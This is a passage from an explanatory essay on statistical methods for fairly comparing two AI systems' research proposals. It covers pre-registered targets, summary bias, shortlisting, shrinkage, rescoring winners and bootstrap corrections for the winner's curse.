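The first step is to write down the target before voting starts, because an organiser who chooses it after seeing the votes can pick one that favours a particular system. For A and B, the target might be the average expert score of a single proposal or the expert score of the best of ten. If it is the best of ten, the organiser should also specify who picks the best, since an expert who reads all ten proposals will usually find a better one than a reviewer who reads only their summaries.

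Comparing equal numbers of proposals helps only if the count includes every attempt. If A's developer generates fifty proposals and submits ten favourites, while B's developer submits the first ten, A has had forty extra chances. Singh and colleagues wanted Chatbot Arena to publish every private score for the same reason. In a small comparison, the organiser can run both systems and keep everything they produce. If the aim is to find the best result for a given budget, the systems should have equal spending instead of equal numbers of attempts.

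The summariser should work from the whole output, and its instructions should list the facts reviewers need. Asking for the main weakness of every proposal is particularly useful, because a system then gains less by leaving out a proposal's flaws.

Each reviewer should see a mix of summaries from both systems, in their own random order. Otherwise a generous reviewer might happen to score most of A's proposals.

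### Shortlisting and checking the rejects

Rejecting a strong proposal removes it from the competition, while passing a weak one to the next stage adds only one unnecessary reading. *The Illusion of Replacement* (2026) describes a literature review with the same trade-off. The review's screening rule accepted many irrelevant records to keep about nine in ten of the relevant ones. To test the rule, a separate rater judged 120 accepted and 120 rejected records in random order, without knowing which were which.

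For A and B, a generous screen means shortlisting several proposals from each system. In the running example, quality and summary noise both have a standard deviation of 1, and the proposal with the highest-scoring of ten summaries has an average quality of 1.09. If an expert reads the top two in full and keeps the better one, the average rises to about 1.3. Reading the top three raises it to about 1.4, and reading all ten raises it to 1.54. Three full readings per system therefore recover most of the quality lost by choosing from summaries alone, provided the expert judges full proposals accurately.

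The sample of rejected outputs is necessary because selection inflates the finalists' scores even when the summaries have no bias. In the example, an organiser who checked only the finalists would measure a summary shift of 1.09 points when the true shift is zero.

Statisticians met this problem long ago. As *Human-AI-Powered Hypothesis Testing* (2026) recounts, Tenenbein worked out in 1970 how to divide a budget between a cheap measurement of many cases and an exact measurement of a few. In 1983, Begg and Greenes showed that when the first screen influences which cases get the exact check, the analysis must account for this to avoid *verification bias*. If experts read the pick and three random rejects from a system's ten proposals, each of those rejects has to represent three of the nine:

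estimated average = (pick's full-view score + 9 × average full-view score of the three rejects) / 10

A case in *proxymate* (2026) shows how much this weighting can matter. Experts had labelled accounts on a messaging platform, drawing them from a review queue that contained far more suspicious accounts than the platform as a whole. Scams made up 31.9% of the labelled sample, but only 3.0% after it was reweighted to represent all accounts. One cheaper measure agreed strongly with the experts in the original sample but failed the same check after reweighting. Summary scores could likewise agree with expert scores among the finalists but not among all the outputs.

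### Measuring a summary shift

To measure the shift, the organiser compares each output's summary score with its full-view score and averages the differences for each system. Suppose a random sample of outputs gives these results:

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Average score from summaries | 6.0 | 6.5 |
| Average score from the full view | 6.0 | 5.5 |
| Estimated summary shift, b | 0 | 1.0 |

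B leads by half a point on summaries and trails by half a point in the full view, so the two systems' shifts between views differ by one point. The sample has to be large enough to show that this difference is unlikely to be due to chance. If summary scores and full-view scores each have a random error with a standard deviation of one point, the difference between the two estimated shifts has a standard error of 2/√m, where m is the number of outputs sampled from each system. Detecting a one-point difference 80% of the time, at the usual 5% significance level, takes about 32 outputs per system. Detecting a half-point difference takes about 126.

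New readers should judge the full outputs, without knowing the summary scores or which outputs are finalists. A reader who knows that a proposal won the first round may look for reasons to agree.

### Discussion and confidence

Reviewers who read carefully can still disagree, especially about research proposals. In TASTE, which Anthropic published in August 2026, Baig and colleagues tested a way to improve agreement. Four AI safety researchers independently scored each group of three proposals, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The team compared each researcher's preferences with those of the two researchers in the other pair, so persuading a partner couldn't directly raise the measured agreement.

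| Researcher's confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All | 53% | 49% |

Discussion alone didn't help, since overall agreement was slightly lower afterwards. The rise from 53% to 68% comes from combining discussion with a filter for strong confidence. Averaging the pre-discussion scores of strongly confident researchers and their partners produced only 57% agreement, so discussion may have added something that averaging doesn't.

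An AI model classified 129 disagreements in the discussion transcripts. It attributed 17% to a researcher misreading the proposal and 9% to a researcher not knowing about earlier work, both of which a partner can easily correct. It attributed another 44% to different expectations about how experiments would turn out or different views of what matters, which an hour of discussion is less likely to settle.

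The 68% is based on about 60 comparisons, so the true figure could plausibly be between 56% and 80%. It is also the highest of the six combinations of confidence and timing, so chance may have inflated it (the winner's curse). In its favour, all seven researchers who gave such judgements showed higher agreement than in their initial preferences, although one improved by only two percentage points.

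For the final benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept pairs only if one researcher was strongly confident about both proposals and had scored them at least two points apart on a five-point scale. They also limited each proposal to ten pairs, because one proposal appeared in 40 of the 166 qualifying pairs. This left 92 pairs, with an estimated agreement of 77%.

That estimate assumes that a different person scores each of the two proposals. In their blog post, Baig and colleagues also give a more conventional figure of 83%, but it covers only the 50 of 92 pairs in which another researcher had scored both proposals.

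The filter discards most of the data. After discussion, the researchers had expressed 353 preferences between proposals in the same group. They were strongly confident in only 65, and only 19 of those had a two-point gap. To get more pairs, the team also compared proposals from different groups. One researcher supplied about 40% of the labels in the final benchmark, and four of the ten supplied none.

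Dropping the close cases is reasonable when the purpose is to test whether AI models can recognise a clearly better proposal, as in TASTE, but it could reverse a comparison between systems. For example, if system A narrowly wins 54 of 90 close comparisons and system B wins 7 of 10 clear ones, A wins 57% overall, but B wins 70% of those left after filtering. Organisers can record reviewers' confidence and use discussion to correct misreadings, but they should keep the uncertain votes in the main result. Filtering also can't remove a shared error, because reviewers who read the same misleading summary may all be confident.

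### Dividing a limited number of reviews

A reviewer can rate a summary thumbs-up or thumbs-down, or compare it with another summary. Ratings take little effort and separate good outputs from bad ones, but comparisons are better at separating two good outputs. Many comparisons are wasted, though, if the organiser starts by pairing outputs at random. *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators* (Goldberger and Rudi, 2026) presents a method for combining ratings and comparisons under a fixed budget.

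Their algorithm keeps an estimate of each candidate's quality and its uncertainty. At each step, it chooses the review that is expected to most reduce serious mistakes about which candidates to select, relative to the review's cost. Most of these mistakes involve candidates near the cutoff. When the budget is nearly spent, the algorithm switches to reviews that could immediately change the selection.

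Goldberger and Rudi tested the method in simulations with 10 to 160 candidates and a budget of four units per candidate. A rating used one unit and was correct 75% of the time, while a comparison used two or three units and was correct 85% of the time. The method typically used the first half of the budget mostly for ratings, spread across nearly all the candidates at first, and then moved gradually to comparisons between the leading ones.

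The measure was expected opportunity cost, the average loss of quality from not selecting the best candidates. Using only ratings made this loss 1.34 to 15.9 times as large as using both ratings and comparisons. Using only comparisons worked about as well as using both when a comparison cost two units. Raising that to three units increased the loss by 57% to 167% with comparisons alone and by 43% to 88% with both.

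An organiser without special software can get much of the benefit by splitting the review budget evenly between ratings and comparisons. The fully adaptive method did better in 22 of 24 settings, by up to 29%, and the even split still used the algorithm to choose which candidates to review. Reviewers can also work at the same time. Dividing the budget into 32 rounds increased the loss by only 5% to 8%, while using four rounds increased it by 31% to 145%.

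The simulated reviewers made mistakes, but on average they preferred the better candidate. Goldberger and Rudi prove that under these conditions the loss approaches zero as the budget grows. With real summaries, a larger budget would instead lead to the output with the most appealing summary. For A and B, the method is therefore useful for choosing finalists, with a separate, equal budget for each system, but it doesn't replace the full readings. The random sample must also remain random, because the algorithm deliberately devotes little of the budget to outputs that look weak.

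Comparing the systems themselves requires enough votes. Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, gives a rule for the number needed to detect a preference 90% of the time:

votes needed ≈ 2.63 / (win rate − 0.5)²

A system that wins 56% of comparisons needs about 731 votes, not counting ties. Lee recommends a pilot of 30 to 100 votes to estimate the win rate, and says a study with too few votes should report that limitation instead of treating the systems as equal. A small pilot gives only a rough estimate, though. With 50 votes, an observed win rate of 56% is compatible with a true rate of about 42% to 70%.

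Lee also shows that concentrating votes on certain types of task rarely helps when small differences between systems are spread across many types. This is compatible with Goldberger and Rudi's result because their method is meant to find a few outstanding candidates, so it can stop evaluating weak ones, whereas a comparison of systems usually needs evidence from the whole range of tasks.

### Shrinking the score

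Discounting scores by their reliability, λ, is usually called *shrinkage*. In the running example, the average is 0, the winning summary scores 2.18 and λ is 0.5, so the estimated quality is 0.5 × 2.18 = 1.09.

The organiser can estimate λ by taking a random sample of outputs that reviewers have scored both ways and fitting a straight line that predicts full-view scores from summary scores. λ is the slope of that line. For example, if outputs that score one point higher on the summary score half a point higher in the full view on average, λ is 0.5. Random errors in the full-view scores make the estimate less precise but don't bias it.

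The same sample allows a better formula than shrinking towards the average summary score:

estimated quality = average full-view score + λ × (summary score − average summary score)

Suppose each of B's summaries makes its proposal look one point too good. The winner then scores 3.18 and the average summary scores 1. Shrinking towards the summary average gives 1 + 0.5 × 2.18 = 2.09, which is one point too high. Replacing the summary average with the full-view average, which is 0, gives the correct score of 0 + 0.5 × 2.18 = 1.09. Each system needs its own averages and its own λ.

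A small sample gives a poor estimate of λ. If full-view readers make random errors of one point, a sample of 20 outputs gives a 95% interval for λ from about 0.1 to 0.9. With 100 outputs, the interval narrows to 0.33 to 0.67, and the corrected score in the first example could still be from 0.7 to 1.5.

The organiser can save work by having two summaries of each output written independently and scored by different reviewers. If the errors in the two sets of scores are unrelated, the correlation between the sets equals λ. But if both summaries tend to leave out the same flaws, the correlation will be higher than λ and the organiser will shrink the scores too little.

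How well shrinkage works also depends on which group of models it is fitted to. In a simulation for *SOTA or Luck?*, a form of shrinkage fitted to all 173 models in a ranking removed only about 22% of the inflation in the winner's score. This is probably because the models ranged from very weak to very strong, so the scores looked reliable overall even though they couldn't separate the few at the top.

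### Scoring the winner again

A more direct correction is to discard the winning score and have new reviewers score the winner again. Their errors didn't affect the selection, so their scores don't tend to be too high. In the running example, the winner's new full-view score would be 1.09 on average. Averaging it with the original 2.18 would keep half of the inflation.

New reviewers have to read more than the old summary. If half of the original noise variance came from the summary and half from the reviewer, new reviewers who read the same summary would give the pick an average of 1.63. An independent second summary would bring the average down to 1.09 if there were no summary shift. A full view also deals with the shift.

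Baig and colleagues generated 40 research proposals with an AI model, tidied up their two favourites and entered them in a selection meeting whose reviewers didn't know that an AI had written them. One came 37th out of 74, and the other came last. The competing proposals were by professional researchers, so the result doesn't measure how much the team had overrated its picks, but this small case does show how differently new readers can judge two favourites from the same pool.

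The winner's curse returns if the organiser uses the new scores to choose again. When an expert reads three finalists and keeps the highest-scoring one, that score is again likely to be too high, though usually by less than before. Someone other than that expert should provide the published score.

When no new reviewers are available, the organiser can split the existing scores, using one part to choose the winner and the other to evaluate it. *Cross-fitting* repeats this with the parts in different roles. In simulations by Berman and colleagues, cross-fitting estimated the winner's true value best when the candidates were similar, but the uncorrected score did best when one was far ahead. They recommend using the uncorrected scores from all the data to choose a candidate, because holding some data back makes the choice less accurate.

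A winner's published score should also have an interval that accounts for the system having been selected for its high score. Zrnic and Fithian's method gives a wide interval when many other systems score close to the winner, and nearly the standard interval when the winner is far ahead. The interval usually extends further below the winner's score than above it.

### Resampling the scores

Resampling estimates how much a ranking depends on the particular tasks in the test. *SOTA or Luck?* uses a version called the m-out-of-N bootstrap. For SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 tasks, it works as follows:

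1. Draw 268 tasks at random, allowing repeats, and rank all the models on those tasks.
2. Take the winner's score on the drawn tasks and subtract the same model's score on all 500.
3. Repeat this 5,000 times and average the differences.
4. Multiply by √(268/500), or 0.73, because scores from 500 tasks are less noisy than scores from 268.

The result, 0.9 percentage points here, is the amount to subtract from the top score. Drawing fewer than 500 tasks matters when the leading models are almost tied, because with 500, chance gaps in the original scores would influence the new rankings too much and the correction would be too small.

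The resampled rankings also show that the two tied leaders have an insecure lead. One finishes first in 30.5% of them and the other in 29.0%, while the third-placed model does so in 26.4%. Grouping models whose plausible ranks overlap puts 13 of the 173 in the top tier. A more cautious organiser could require each model's range to cover 95% of its resampled ranks instead of 80%, which would raise that number to 24.

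Other tests give similar results. In 12 of the 14 benchmarks, more than one model is in the top tier. The largest correction, 3.86 percentage points, is for an instruction-following test with only 50 tasks, where 19 of 81 models share the top tier. Halving the inflation requires about four times as many tasks.

To check the method, the researchers chose winners on half of each benchmark's tasks and rescored them on the other half. The correction reduced the average size of the winner's inflation from 2.38 points to 0.73. In a simulation with known true scores, it reduced the average inflation from 1.41 points to 0.21. The typical error in a single score fell only from 2.0 points to about 1.5, because resampling removes the tendency to overrate winners but not random error.

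*The Leaderboard Lottery* (2026) found that the reported winner was really the best model between 0% and 58% of the time in simulations based on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of AI models. The paper's remedy also uses resampling, but it produces a list of plausible winners rather than a corrected top score. The list should include the true best model at least 95% of the time, and these lists contained 8 to 35 models. A simulated version of Chatbot Arena was similarly unstable, so the problem affects rankings based on pairwise votes as well as those based on test scores.

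If systems A and B have written proposals on many topics, the organiser should resample whole topics and select the best proposal again each time. Resampling individual votes would treat several opinions about one summary as separate evidence about the system.

Resampling can't remove a summary shift, because each resample reuses the same inflated scores. If B's summaries put it ahead of a better system across 100 pairs of proposals, as in the earlier example of a one-point shift, almost every resampled ranking would also put B first, and the organiser would be very confident of the wrong answer. The corrections in *SOTA or Luck?* also take the judges' existing scores as given.

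### Whether full reading is worth the time

At 32 minutes per full proposal, reading all the summaries plus three finalists and one random reject from each system takes about four and a half hours per topic, compared with almost eleven for reading all twenty proposals in full. The six finalists take just over three of those hours. For a laboratory that wants one good project, reading them adds only about 3% to the total time, since each project in the follow-up study by Si and colleagues took about 100 hours to carry out.

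Ranking the systems takes longer, about 34 hours, because detecting a one-point difference in summary shift requires reading 32 outputs per system. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how likely the summary ranking is to be wrong, how much worse the wrong system is and how often people will use it. Suppose the ranking has a 20% chance of being wrong, and the wrong system's proposals are half a point worse. A check that always corrected the mistake would then improve proposals by an average of 0.1 points. If the laboratory would spend an hour of expert time to improve a proposal by half a point, the check is worth 12 minutes per proposal, so it would take about 170 proposals to justify the 34 hours.

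It takes many votes to tell apart two systems of nearly equal quality, and choosing the worse one does little harm. By Lee's rule, confirming a 55% win rate would take about 1,050 votes, and most users would do better to accept a tie and choose the cheaper system. Reading outputs in full is easier to justify when a bad output could do serious damage, or when many people will rely on a published ranking.

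Adding more summaries is a poor substitute for full readings for estimating a system's average quality. If λ is 0.5 and full-view readers have a one-point error, adding summary scores for hundreds of other outputs makes 32 full readings about as precise as 43 full readings alone. Summaries are more useful for finding good outputs. If time runs short, an organiser who wants to rank systems should therefore cut finalists before cutting the random sample, while a laboratory that wants one good proposal should cut the random sample first.
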